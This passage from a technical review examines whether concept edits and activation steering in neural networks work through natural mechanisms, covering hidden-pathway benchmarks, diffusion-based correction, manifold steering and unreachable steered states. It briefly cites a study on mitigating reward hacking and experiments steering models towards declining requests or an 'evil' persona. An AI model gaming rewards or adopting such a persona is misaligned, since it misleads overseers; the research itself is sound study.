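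The in-range family is a harder test. HPC corrects each unit separately, so it doesn't change an unnatural combination of values that are each ordinary. Abid and colleagues' bounds on single concepts have the same weakness. The projection can detect some of these combinations, but it did little better than chance on the gender task in GPT-2 and no better in Qwen.

The figures are also less stable than their two decimal places suggest. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66. AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76 for HPC and from 0.72 to 0.51 for the check by Grant and colleagues. Local-PCA distance was below chance in both runs.

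### How readily a search finds the pathways

DAS training rewards any direction that produces the requested answer, so it should tend to find a hidden pathway that is easy to activate. On the gender task, Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that already contained visible pathways, and between 81% and 100% of its successes were pathway-dominated. On the agreement task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but between 47% and 76% in Qwen. They attribute the low share in GPT-2 to a strong natural signal for number, which makes a shortcut less useful.

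They also kept DAS from using the 32 directions in which the edited layer varied most and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. With visible pathways, DAS still succeeded on about 8% to 26% of gender examples, depending on the model and family. At least 76% of those successes were pathway-dominated. High accuracy after such a search is therefore poor evidence that the model normally uses the direction it finds.

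Liu and Chen found that a plausibility term helped when applied to the later layers of GPT-2, where it penalised DAS for producing downstream activity unlike that of natural runs with the requested answer. For visible pathways on the gender task, the pathway-dominated share of successes fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not fix the restricted search, which could not use the genuine signal, and 92% to 100% of its remaining successes were still pathway-dominated. Liu and Chen did not test the CL loss of Grant and colleagues, which compares vectors at the edited layer, so the benchmark does not show which of the two penalties works better.

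### Models without planted pathways

Planted pathways can show that a detector fails, but not how often real networks contain similar pathways. Liu and Chen therefore ran HPC on the original models and counted the successes that scored above 1, which means that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural margin. For whole-vector patches, average differences and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and Pythia and zero in Qwen.

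Restricted DAS gave more mixed results. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one main direction and the usual DAS direction excluded, it succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, and none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. The genuine signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions. In Qwen, with one or four main directions excluded, about 30% of the successes on the agreement task scored above 1 (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as did 12% to 14% on the gender task. All of these high-scoring successes came from edits to the last word's vector at one layer. They may involve hidden pathways, but this is unconfirmed, partly because correcting some units can make later layers compensate, which distorts the score.

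The low figures for ordinary edits do not rule out wrong-mechanism successes. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of such successes from the visible families but at most 2.6% from the in-range family. HPC also corrects only MLP units at the last word, so it can miss pathways that work through attention, which draws information from other words.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied unmodified models. They compared the effect of a DAS direction with the effect of patching the whole vector at the same place, as Makelov and colleagues had done for an MLP in GPT-2. Across six small models, they tested 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. At 4,300 of these, the DAS direction changed the output, but patching the whole vector had no significant positive effect, even together with another region that might help. Attention mattered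 at these places, since keeping the later attention patterns as they were in the original run removed 75% of the combined effect.

Most of these effects were small: the median was 4% of the change from replacing the whole input, and nine in ten were below 43%. This is compatible with Liu and Chen's low figures, since HPC does not correct attention and their percentages cover only edits that changed the answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz say the effects have the behavioural signature of a hidden pathway, which is a weaker claim than having traced one.

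Their results also bear on the size of an edit. If Δ is the difference between two natural vectors and d is a direction of length 1, the edit satisfies

$$\lVert (d \cdot \Delta)\, d \rVert \leq \lVert \Delta \rVert$$

so it is never longer than the natural difference. In the edema example too, the unnatural edit was shorter than the natural change. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess effect another way, by training the direction to match the effect of the whole vector instead of pushing the answer as far as possible.

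### Closeness as a reassurance

Researchers often treat small edits as safe. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) gives the usual reason, that small interventions are less likely to move a model off-manifold. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites cosine similarities above 0.99 between its edited and original activations as reassurance about its edits. But most pairs of natural activations in that experiment had a similarity of at least 0.997, so the measure can do little to distinguish good edits from bad ones. The study's five different kinds of intervention gave consistent results, which is better support for its findings.

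The software library *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) automates this judgement for reward models, which score the answers of language models during training. It flags a patched vector if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2, and calls the patch pernicious if it also changes the score by at least a tenth of the original difference. Vectors in the models Nadaf tested have 4,096 coordinates. If these were normally distributed, natural vectors would lie at a distance of about 64. Taken literally, the rule would therefore flag almost every vector, and call almost any patch with a large enough effect pernicious. A higher threshold would fix that problem, but it could still pass edits like those Liu and Chen found, which stay close to natural activations but succeed through the wrong mechanism.

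How far their result extends to untouched networks depends on how far natural hidden pathways lie from natural activations. The planted units respond less than one standard deviation beyond the highest benchmark reading, so a small edit can easily activate them. If natural pathways require larger departures, distance would be more useful. The Qwen candidates suggest that they do, since their local-PCA distances were 2.5 to 7 times those of whole-vector patches at the same place. A large distance may still be a reason to inspect an edit, but a small one does not rule out a bad edit.

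Choosing edits by minimum distance could make the problem worse, depending on the goal. A search for the nearest vector that changes the model's answer will use a hidden pathway whenever that is the shortest route, much as the search for the nearest "4" produced a faded 9. The method of Laguna and colleagues targets only a new probe reading, so nothing in its objective favors a shortcut in the downstream network, though it may activate one by accident. Liu and Chen did not test probe-guided edits.

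A strict limit on the size of an edit can also remove the effect the researcher wants. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines steering, which adds a direction vector to a language model's activations while it runs. When the vector was about as large as the natural change between two tasks, it had almost no effect. Inserting the target task's own activation at the same layer also had almost no effect. Only a much larger vector changed the answer.

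## Edited activations moved back toward natural ones

Liu and Chen found that an edit's distance from natural activations is a poor guide to whether it works for the right reason. Researchers still use the distribution of natural activations to repair edits, by moving an edited vector back towards it, or to choose edits that stay near it from the start. They often do this because adding a lot of a concept's direction vector to a language model's activations can make the text incoherent, whereas adding a little changes it slightly.

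### Concept strength against fluency

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured both sides of this trade-off. For each prompt, they prepared one answer that expresses the concept, such as a favourable restaurant review, and one that expresses its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities p₊ and p₋, then

$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{p_+}{p_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{p_+ + p_-}{1 - p_+ - p_-}$$

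Suppose steering changes the probabilities of the two answers from 0.06 and 0.02 to 0.009 and 0.001. Preference rises from 1.1 to 2.2, but utility falls from −2.4 to −4.6 because the model now rarely gives either answer.

In two language models, preference rose almost in proportion to the strength of small edits and then levelled off. Utility was highest with little or no steering and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. The curves looked similar when the researchers changed the models' weights instead of adding a vector.

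Xu and colleagues attribute the fall in utility to activations leaving their natural region. They assume that the downstream network works less well the farther activations move from that region. The resulting formula fits the curves closely, but other explanations for a smooth decline might also fit them. Their utility score also falls when the model is more likely to give a fluent answer that differs from both prepared ones. A more informative test would be to move the steered activations back toward their natural region and check whether fluency returns while the concept remains.

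### Adding noise and removing it again

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, tried this with a diffusion model, a network that learns a distribution by learning to remove noise from samples. They recorded a billion activation vectors as Llama models read web text, and mixed each vector z with random noise ε:

$$z_t = (1 - t)\,z + t\,\varepsilon$$

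The diffusion model û learns to predict ε − z from the mixture and the noise level t. Starting from a noisy vector, one can then remove the noise in small steps from t to a lower level t′:

$$z_{t'} = z_t + (t' - t)\,\hat u(z_t, t)$$

To correct an edit, the program adds the steering vector, rescales the result to the usual range of each coordinate, and mixes it with noise at t = 0.5. A diffusion model then removes the noise in about 20 steps, and the program restores the original scale and passes the vector to the downstream network. Adding more noise allows the diffusion model to change the vector more.

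Luo and colleagues adapted this procedure from SDEdit, a method that makes roughly edited images realistic. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie used a related idea for visual counterfactuals in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023). A faint pattern can make a classifier label a 9 as a 4, but noise would hide that pattern and the denoiser would probably restore an ordinary 9. They therefore search for changes that still produce the new label after denoising. Luo and colleagues apply the denoiser only after the edit, and their procedure includes no check that the requested concept is still there.

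In the correlated two-coordinate layer, the Euclidean edit removed the concept by moving (1, 1) to (−1, 1). The table shows what can be lost when a perfect diffusion model of this layer corrects the edited vector. Natural vectors have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 2.

| Noise level t | Average corrected vector | Probe's probability for that vector | Average squared Mahalanobis distance |
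|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | (−1, 1) | 0.12 | 10.0 |
| 0.2 | (−0.87, 0.87) | 0.15 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | (−0.41, 0.41) | 0.31 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | (−0.11, 0.11) | 0.44 | 2.0 |

At t = 0.5, the vector is nearly ordinary, but the correction has undone part of the edit and also changed the second coordinate. On average, the correction keeps 80% of a displacement along the diagonal, where natural vectors vary most, but only 41% of one across it. It is therefore most likely to erase edits to concepts whose directions vary little in the training text.

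In language models, the correction allowed stronger steering at about the same fluency. These are the settings that Luo and colleagues matched for their example texts:

| What they steered | Strength without correction | Strength with correction | Fluency without and with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 and 2.6 (lower is better) |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.56 and 0.65 (out of 2) |
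| An "evil" persona | 2.0 | 3.0 | 34 and 34 (out of 100) |

For the first two rows, a strength of 1 means the steering vector is as long as the average activation. The persona row uses its own scale.

A higher strength alone is weak evidence that the correction helps, because the correction removes part of what the steering adds. Luo and colleagues therefore also compared how strongly the text expressed the concept at equal fluency, with another language model as judge. The corrected edits did better for 500 randomly chosen autoencoder features and for all three personas tested. If the correction had merely weakened the edits, the results would have matched those of weaker steering without it, so at least some of the lost fluency must come from damage that the correction can repair. In the sentiment experiments, the correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the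 average activation, which is a very large edit.

The example texts are weaker evidence that the correction preserves the intended concept. A model steered towards positive sentiment had to continue a sentence about plans the government had announced. Without the correction, it wrote a number with a long string of zeros. The corrected model wrote fluently about a new railway line, but the text was hardly positive.

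Other content can disappear as well. In another example, the prompt asked for the solution of a cubic equation while the researchers steered towards proper nouns and dates. The corrected text gave an invented history of the equation, full of years, and never solved it. The uncorrected text didn't solve it either, so the correction may not be the cause. But a better score for concept and fluency doesn't mean that the text fulfils the rest of the request.

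The correction also alters activations that nobody has edited. When Luo and colleagues applied it to every word in 2,048 passages, the language model's prediction loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198 when they rebuilt the same activations with a sparse autoencoder. On a version of the model trained to follow instructions, the increases were 0.086 and 0.222. The researchers suggest that also giving the diffusion model the clean activation could preserve more of the original information.

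These averages give little information about rare inputs. To check the diffusion model, Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two collections of vectors. For the smaller Llama model, the best generated vectors scored 0.53, against 0.22 for two sets of real vectors. For the larger one, the figures were 5.93 and 2.60. If one real vector in a thousand belonged to a group ten standard deviations from the rest, in a direction with variance 1, a diffusion model that missed the group entirely would raise its distance by only about 0.0025. That model could then replace a rare but real activation with a common one, as if repairing damage.

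The diffusion model also handles each word's vector separately, so it cannot ensure that neighbouring corrected vectors fit together.

### A curve through the days of the week

For ordered concepts, one can try to stay among natural activations throughout the edit. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, along with similar questions about months, letters and people's ages. They averaged the layer 28 activation vectors for each answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The weekdays and months form loops, and the letters and ages form open curves.

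The usual way to steer from one answer to another follows a straight line between their averages, z₀ and z₁. Manifold steering follows the curve:

$$z_{\text{straight}}(t) = (1 - t)\,z_0 + t\,z_1, \qquad z_{\text{curve}}(t) = s\big((1 - t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

Here t runs from 0 to 1, u₀ and u₁ are the two answers' positions along the curve, and s turns a position into an activation vector. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be 22% of the radius from the centre, far from every day. The midpoint along the curve would lie between Tuesday and Wednesday.

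The model's answers followed the same pattern. Along the curve, probability moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between non-neighbouring days, and near the middle of the line, unrelated words became more likely than any single valid answer in some tasks.

To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted another curve, 𝓜, through the average answer probabilities of the unedited model. They then added up the distance from it along each path:

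$$E = \int_0^1 \min_{q \in \mathcal{M}} d(p_t, q)\, dt, \qquad d(p, q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

Here p_t is the model's output at step t, and d is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

They also worked in the opposite direction, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The search did not use the activation curve, but the paths it found were closer to the curve than straight lines were. In the last two columns, a value of 1 would mean a perfect match with the curve.

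| Task | Unnaturalness, curve | Unnaturalness, straight line | Match of the path found | Match of the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The comparison matters mainly for partial edits. Both methods start and end at the averages for the two answers, so fully replacing Monday with Thursday produces nearly the same vector with either. The curve therefore doesn't undo a completed edit, but it does little to make one more natural.

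The edit's effect on other concepts depends on how researchers apply it. Wurgaft and colleagues replace the model's activation with a point on the curve, which can erase other information about the prompt, though simple arithmetic questions contain little of it. They also tested for side effects by teaching the model, within the prompt, to treat unrelated words as places on a 5 × 5 grid. They fitted a surface instead of a curve, and steering horizontally along it barely changed the vertical position. This is good evidence that a second concept can be held fixed, but the researchers knew both concepts and how their values were arranged.

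A natural path also does not guarantee the requested answer. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) repeated the four tasks with paths based on a learned measure of distance, trained to reflect differences in the model's outputs. At the end of the path, the target answer was 1.4 to 5.7 times as probable as with the better of the two earlier methods. The outputs along the way were more natural for weekdays and months but less natural for letters and ages.

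### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

The weekday curve passes through seven measured averages, and the fitting procedure fills in the points between them. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, October 2026) tests whether the model uses those points and concludes that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle.

Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and moved the activation for the day's name around the ring in equal steps. At layer 2, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. At layer 28, where Wurgaft and colleagues had steered, it changed more smoothly. Gupta and colleagues argue that a change in position this late in the network translates fairly directly into word probabilities, whereas earlier edits pass through many layers that can pull the vector towards one day or another.

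They also measured how strongly a late layer responds to tiny changes at layer 2. For changes along the ring, the response was stronger between days than at the days themselves, by a factor of 3.7 in Llama, 6.7 in Mistral 7B and only 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. Earlier work had found that natural activations tend to lie where small changes have little effect, so this pattern suggests that the activations between days are unnatural. But when the researchers measured changes in all directions, the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01, respectively, and they caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations.

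Their other experiments looked for something the gaps might represent, such as time of day, since late on Monday is close to Tuesday. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved the weekday vector around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far.

The researchers then used prompts that ask what time a train leaves. Steering halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large step in a separate direction, from late to early, made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier, and the reverse step made it 1.1 hours later.

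Uncertainty between two days was another candidate. As sentences became less definite about which day a flight leaves, the vectors moved from one day's position straight towards the centre of the ring instead of around the ring towards the other day. For pairs of days two apart, the vectors' average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius.

Ordinary text did not fill the gaps either. In 32,799 excerpts ending in a weekday, vectors for the same day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the ring's radius. Gupta and colleagues then swapped in the other six days at the end of each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven vectors from each. The spread fell to 0.23, leaving seven distinct clusters, because context had mostly shifted all seven days together. The vector for a real "Wednesday" can therefore lie far from the fitted curve, and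 forcing it onto the curve would remove information about its context.

The averages do lie in calendar order around a loop, and Gupta and colleagues do not dispute that steering along it near the output gives more natural answers than steering along a straight line. But not every point on the loop necessarily represents an intermediate value, and a smooth change in outputs does not prove that the vectors behind it are natural. The midpoint between two natural vectors had the same problem in the four-coordinate network of Grant and colleagues.

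The challenge covers only weekdays, which are discrete. Wurgaft and colleagues also steered a small video model that predicts the movement of a car in a valley. When they steered along a straight line between two positions, the predicted car became blurred or ambiguously placed, but along the curve it moved smoothly uphill. A car can be at every point in between, so a continuous curve is easier to justify for this model.

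### Drawing a vector for the opposite label

One can also generate a replacement from the requested concept instead of correcting an edited vector. In November 2026, Rountree, Verma and colleagues, in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, did this for networks that represent each concept with its own vector. The vector's length indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can encode how it appears in that input. To obtain a vector for the opposite label, they use a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns random noise into samples:

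$$\tilde m_j \sim p_\psi(\,\cdot \mid 1 - c_j,\; x)$$

Here x is the input, c_j is 1 if concept j is present and 0 if not, and m̃_j is the new vector for that concept.

This preserves the requested concept, which a projection may not. In the edema example, the edited vector (3, 1) is equally far from healthy lungs, near (1, 1), and lungs with edema, near (3, 3). If only one X-ray in ten shows edema, a perfect diffusion model with t = 0.5 would move this vector to the edema group only about a third of the time, because healthy lungs are much more common. A sample from the distribution for "edema present" would land near (3, 3) every time. The rarity of edema doesn't make the edit less likely to succeed, although the flow still needs enough examples to learn what edema looks like.

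However, a sample can lose details of the original. In the correlated two-coordinate layer, the covariance-based edit to (−1, −0.6) kept the second coordinate 0.2 above the value expected from the first, as in the original. If a vector were sampled given only that the first coordinate is −1, the second would average −0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the original's 0.2 offset would not be preserved. Rountree and colleagues also give the flow the input x so that it can keep such details. But each input has only one label, so the flow never trains on the same road both with and without a left turn and has to generalise from similar roads.

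They use the samples to train the network, through a loss that applies to absent concepts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j:\, c_j = 0} \big\lVert g(m_{j \leftarrow \tilde m_j}) - g(m) \big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The downstream network g receives the concept vectors m with one replaced by its sample. In a driving task, for instance, the program inserts a typical "left turn" vector while the car is going straight and penalises any change in the controls. Laguna and colleagues trained their network to respond to edits, whereas this loss trains g to ignore certain ones.

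The inserted vector may also be realistic by itself but not in combination with the vectors already present. Exactly one of "left", "right" and "straight" applies to each driving image, but the program leaves the "straight" vector in place when it adds "left turn". The network therefore trains on a combination that no image has. Rountree and colleagues do not test how realistic the samples are, either individually or in combination.

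The researchers measured how much of the change in the network's output passed through concepts that were actually present. In an aircraft control task, the share was 94.5% with the flow-based loss and three others, and 88.1% without them. The driving task tested the flow-based loss, which uses samples, separately from the others. With 16 numbers per concept, adding only that loss raised the share from 63.5% to 77.2%. The three other losses, which are simpler and need no samples, did about as well, raising it to 76.2%. All four together gave 75.3%.

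For these measurements, Rountree and colleagues replaced the flow with concept vectors from similar real inputs. They changed mutually exclusive concepts together so that every resulting combination of labels occurs in the data. This enforces realism more strictly, but it excludes rare cases because each comparison needs at least 100 test inputs on both sides. Bird photographs with 112 attributes had too few matching examples, so the researchers set one concept at a time to "absent" instead.

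## Language model states that no prompt produces

Steering adds the same vector to a language model's activations at every word. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, almost surely, no prompt could have put the model in the resulting state. "Non-surjective" means that there are activation vectors that no prompt produces.

### Random, mean-difference and adversarial vectors

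A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a finite vocabulary, and accepts prompts only up to some length. It therefore has finitely many prompts, and each layer has finitely many natural activation vectors in a continuous space. Suppose a program adds a vector v, with strength λ, at one layer. The state at position i becomes

$$z'_i = z_i + \lambda v$$

where z_i is the natural state for the same tokens. Another prompt gives this state at position k only if λv is exactly the difference between that prompt's state and z_i. There are finitely many such differences, so a vector drawn from a continuous distribution has no chance of being one of them. Mishra and colleagues prove this result for random vectors in a more general form, in which the model's weights are random too.

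Researchers usually steer with a mean difference, the average state for prompts that show a behaviour minus the average for prompts that do not. Both this vector and the natural states depend on the model's weights, and that shared dependence might make a steered state equal a natural one. The second theorem rules this out with probability one if each set has at least two prompts, some prompt in one set differs in length from some prompt in the other, and no position has the same token throughout a set.

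A small example shows why one prompt per set is too few. Suppose two prompts without the behaviour give the states (1, 0) and (1, 2), and two with it give (4, 0) and (6, 2). The averages differ by (4, 0), so steering moves (1, 0) to (5, 0), which none of these prompts produces. With only the first prompt in each set, the difference would be (3, 0), and steering would move (1, 0) to (4, 0), which the first prompt with the behaviour does produce.

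Mishra and colleagues say that all practical sets meet their conditions. Chat models are a possible exception, because software wraps every request in the same opening and closing markers, so some positions have the same token in every request. A weaker condition is probably enough for the proof, since markers common to both sets tend to cancel in the subtraction.

The third theorem concerns an adversarial vector, chosen so that the steered state at one position equals another prompt's state. The two states almost surely differ at the next position. For example, if the gap between the prompts' states is (3, 0) at one token and (2, 1) at the next, adding (3, 0) at both tokens misses the other prompt's state at the second token by (1, −1). An edit that uses a different vector at each position can avoid this problem. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) writes the effect of an added instruction as this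 kind of edit, with vectors that depend on the instruction, the original prompt and the response so far.

The proofs extend a result from *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) that different prompts almost surely give different states at their last token. The squared distance between two such states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, (a − b)² is zero only on the line a = b, and a random point in the plane has zero probability of landing on that line. One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is therefore enough to prove the result. The result still holds after a finite number of ordinary training steps, because they cannot map a region with volume into a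 set with no volume. Mishra and colleagues apply the argument to the distance between a steered state and a natural one, and construct a separating set of weights for each case.

"Almost surely" therefore refers to the random weights that training starts from. It does not measure how far a steered state is from the nearest natural one.

### Searching for a matching prompt

Nobody can try every prompt, so the experiments search only a few likely places. One search uses SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its states at one layer. SipIt tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the first state, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position.

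Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on three small chat models with two steering vectors, using ten prompts for each vector. One vector changed whether the model declined a request, and the other gave it an "evil" persona. SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered states in all three models, but it failed at the first token every time when given steered states.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, SipIt compares at most two million states for a 20-token prompt, although there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of that length. When the researchers accepted the nearest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, even with strong steering. In those cases, the distance to the nearest match is the length of the added vector, so it is not independent evidence that the state is unnatural. The recovered prompts produced unsteered answers.

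Another search placed up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before the request. With 32 or 64 examples, a Llama model often behaved much as it did under steering, but its states had moved farther from the steered ones. In the other models, the distance rose less or hardly at all. A long prefix changes a state in many ways unrelated to the behaviour, so a comparison along the steering direction alone would be more informative.

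In a simpler and more convincing test, the researchers told the Llama model to copy out a steered answer. It did so word for word, but its states at those words still did not match the steered ones, so identical text can come from different states. Different edits can also have similar effects, as Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) found in *Activation Flow* with a steering direction nearly perpendicular to the usual mean-difference direction.

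Mishra and colleagues conclude that successful steering is not evidence that a prompt could cause the same behaviour. They are right, but their theorems do not show that prompts cannot cause the behaviour, and the prompts with many examples sometimes caused it.

### An exact match is too strict a test

An edited state z′ is exactly reachable if some prompt s gives h(s) = z′. It is approximately reachable if

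$$\min_{s}\; \lVert h(s) - z' \rVert \leq \varepsilon$$

for a tolerance ε that someone has to choose. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate reachability to future work, but plausibility depends on it much more than on an exact match.

The exact test rejects nearly every edit, whatever its size, so it cannot help anyone choose between edits. The theorems apply equally to a steering vector with a length of one billionth and to one that makes the text incoherent. The vectors that Luo and colleagues corrected with a diffusion model would almost certainly fail too, as would most points on the weekday curve used for manifold steering.

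A test that requires an exact match can even reject natural states. Computers round their calculations, and the rounding can depend on which other prompts the computer processes at the same time, so one prompt can give slightly different states on two runs. Mishra and colleagues had this problem in their experiments, so they counted a match when one token's state was about ten times closer than the next best, which already tests for nearness rather than an exact match.

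Rounding also limits the theorems, which assume exact real numbers. A layer with 2,048 coordinates of 16 bits each has at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible states. A vocabulary of 131,072 tokens allows 2³²⁷⁷⁶ prompts of 1,928 tokens, so some of them must share a last-token state. These collisions seem to be very rare among ordinary prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons in six models and found none. The searches by Mishra and colleagues gave similar results on a Llama model whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits.

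The argument from a finite set of prompts applies much less to image classifiers, because pixel values can vary almost continuously and an image usually has more pixels than a late layer has coordinates. Some image might therefore produce an edited vector, but that image could look like noise to a person. Language models raise a similar problem. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that an input built to approximate a model's output need not resemble the original input at all. A state that only gibberish can produce is reachable but implausible, so it is useful to compare edited states with states from text that people actually write.

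Nearness to such states is not sufficient either, since Liu and Chen found successful edits that stayed close to natural activations and worked through a hidden pathway. One can instead ask whether the rest of the network receives what a prompt would have sent it. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, study this for attention heads. A head computes a weighted average

$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

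where v_j is the information it takes from token j and a_j is the attention that token receives.

Suppose the last token of a prompt has attention 1 and value 2, and the earlier tokens have a total attention of 4 and an average value of 1. Adding an instruction token with attention 3 and value 6 gives an attention head output of (4 + 2 + 18)/8 = 3. Without the instruction, steering the last token to attention 4 and value 5 also gives (4 + 20)/8 = 3, but the steered token may be in a state that no prompt produces.

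Zhu and Zhu prove that a steering vector can match a prompt's effect on a single attention head if some change to a token's state alters the attention it receives but leaves its value unchanged. The proof holds all other states fixed. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, the match became less accurate as the state attending to the context changed, and tended to be less accurate with more instruction tokens or more steered tokens. The result shows that a steered state can have a prompt-like effect on one head even if no prompt produces that exact state. It does not extend to the whole model, and Zhu and Zhu do not claim that it does.

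### Recourse for a loan applicant

Researchers call a counterfactual explanation "recourse" if the applicant who receives it could act on it. Verma and colleagues note that recent counterfactual methods often include this requirement, so the two terms now overlap.

Apart from fixed and one-way features, recourse has to allow for changes that bring others with them. For an applicant who might take a two-year degree, the restrictions could be

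$$x'_{\text{birthplace}} = x_{\text{birthplace}}, \qquad x'_{\text{education}} \geq x_{\text{education}}, \qquad x'_{\text{age}} \geq x_{\text{age}} + 2 \;\text{ if the degree is new}$$

The last restriction can make advice that seems sound fail. The hypothetical lender's 50-year-old applicant, who owed £10,000, needed an income of £45,000 to reach a score of zero. If the applicant needs the degree to earn that much, they will be 52 when they reapply, and their score will be 50 + 45 − 20 − 78 = −3. They would need £48,000 to reach zero. Verma and colleagues add that such advice also assumes the lender's model stays the same in the meantime.

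*CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek et al., 2026) builds a counterfactual one change at a time and enforces fixed and one-way features by removing forbidden changes from the options at each step. On census income data, the researchers fixed sex, race, native country and marital status, and allowed age and education only to rise. Every counterfactual satisfied these rules by construction, and 97% still changed the prediction, compared with 99% without the rules. The average distance for numerical features rose from 0.22 to 0.28. But each rule applies to a single feature, so the rules allow a new degree with no change in age.

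### What "actionable" could mean for an edit

A program carries out a concept edit, so there is no direct equivalent of the applicant's list of possible steps. "Actionable" could still have three meanings for an edit, a division original to this report.

Plausibility could mean that some input would produce the edited state. This matters when someone wants to draw conclusions about what users can make a model do. The coordinates of a hidden layer are linked, much as input features are, because changing a real image never changes just one coordinate. Requiring an input that produces exactly the edited state is too strict for this purpose, for the reasons already given. Requiring only that ordinary inputs produce nearby states is closer to what recourse needs.

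It could also mean that the user is entitled and able to judge the concept. A radiologist who corrects a reading of "edema" in the method of Laguna and colleagues meets both conditions. A loan applicant may know better than the bank whether they will repay, but the bank has good reason not to let them overwrite its estimate. A developer may be entitled to change a feature that nobody knows how to interpret. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* that non-expert users could come to understand a model intuitively by turning "knobs" for its concepts. But access to a knob does not give users the knowledge to judge its setting, and someone who turns up "truthfulness" may still be unable to tell whether the answer is true.

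Finally, it could mean that a developer can act on what the edit reveals, as with the skin classifier that Abid and colleagues examined. For this use, the edit must affect the output through computations that the model also performs on real inputs, or the developer may try to fix a fault that never occurs in practice. The edited state doesn't have to be reachable, and no user has to be able to judge the concept.

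An edit can satisfy one of these meanings and fail another. For example, a doctor can judge both edema and lung opacity, but hardly any X-ray would produce a state with edema and no lung opacity.

### Changes suggested as a list of concepts

In *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models*, the suggested change is a list of concepts that a person can read. The model computes one hidden vector for the input and another, z′, for a different label that the user requests. The same small network turns each vector into concept labels, and a second network f predicts the class from those labels alone:

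$$c' \sim p(c \mid z'), \qquad y' = f(c')$$

Because f receives only zeros and ones, z′ can affect the class only through the concepts. The combination of concepts may still not occur in any real example.

The paper illustrates this with a knee X-ray showing a narrow joint space and bone spurs, which the model grades as level 2 arthritis. If a user removes the bone spurs from the concept list, the grade stays at 2. If the user requests grade 1, the model suggests a normal joint space with the bone spurs still present.

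In the experiments, the suggested concepts produced the requested class 96.4% of the time on sums of handwritten digits and 99.0% on bird species. The best of four existing methods, applied to ordinary concept bottleneck models, reached 94.7% and 95.2%. The suggestions also changed nearly as few concepts as possible while staying similar to combinations in the training data.

The paper presents these measures as evidence of actionability and treats each changed concept as a burden on the user. But nobody acted on a suggestion in the tests, and some of the concepts, such as a bird's wing colour or the width of a patient's joint, cannot be changed by choice. The training objective also has no term for concepts that cannot change or can change in only one direction. The results are better evidence of validity, sparsity and plausibility than of recourse.

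Two other results fit the remaining meanings of "actionable" better. When a user supplies the right class, the model can generate suggested corrections to its concept readings. This helps a doctor who is more certain of the diagnosis than of the individual findings. When the researchers added noise to the readings, these corrections were up to 78 percentage points more accurate than those from other methods.

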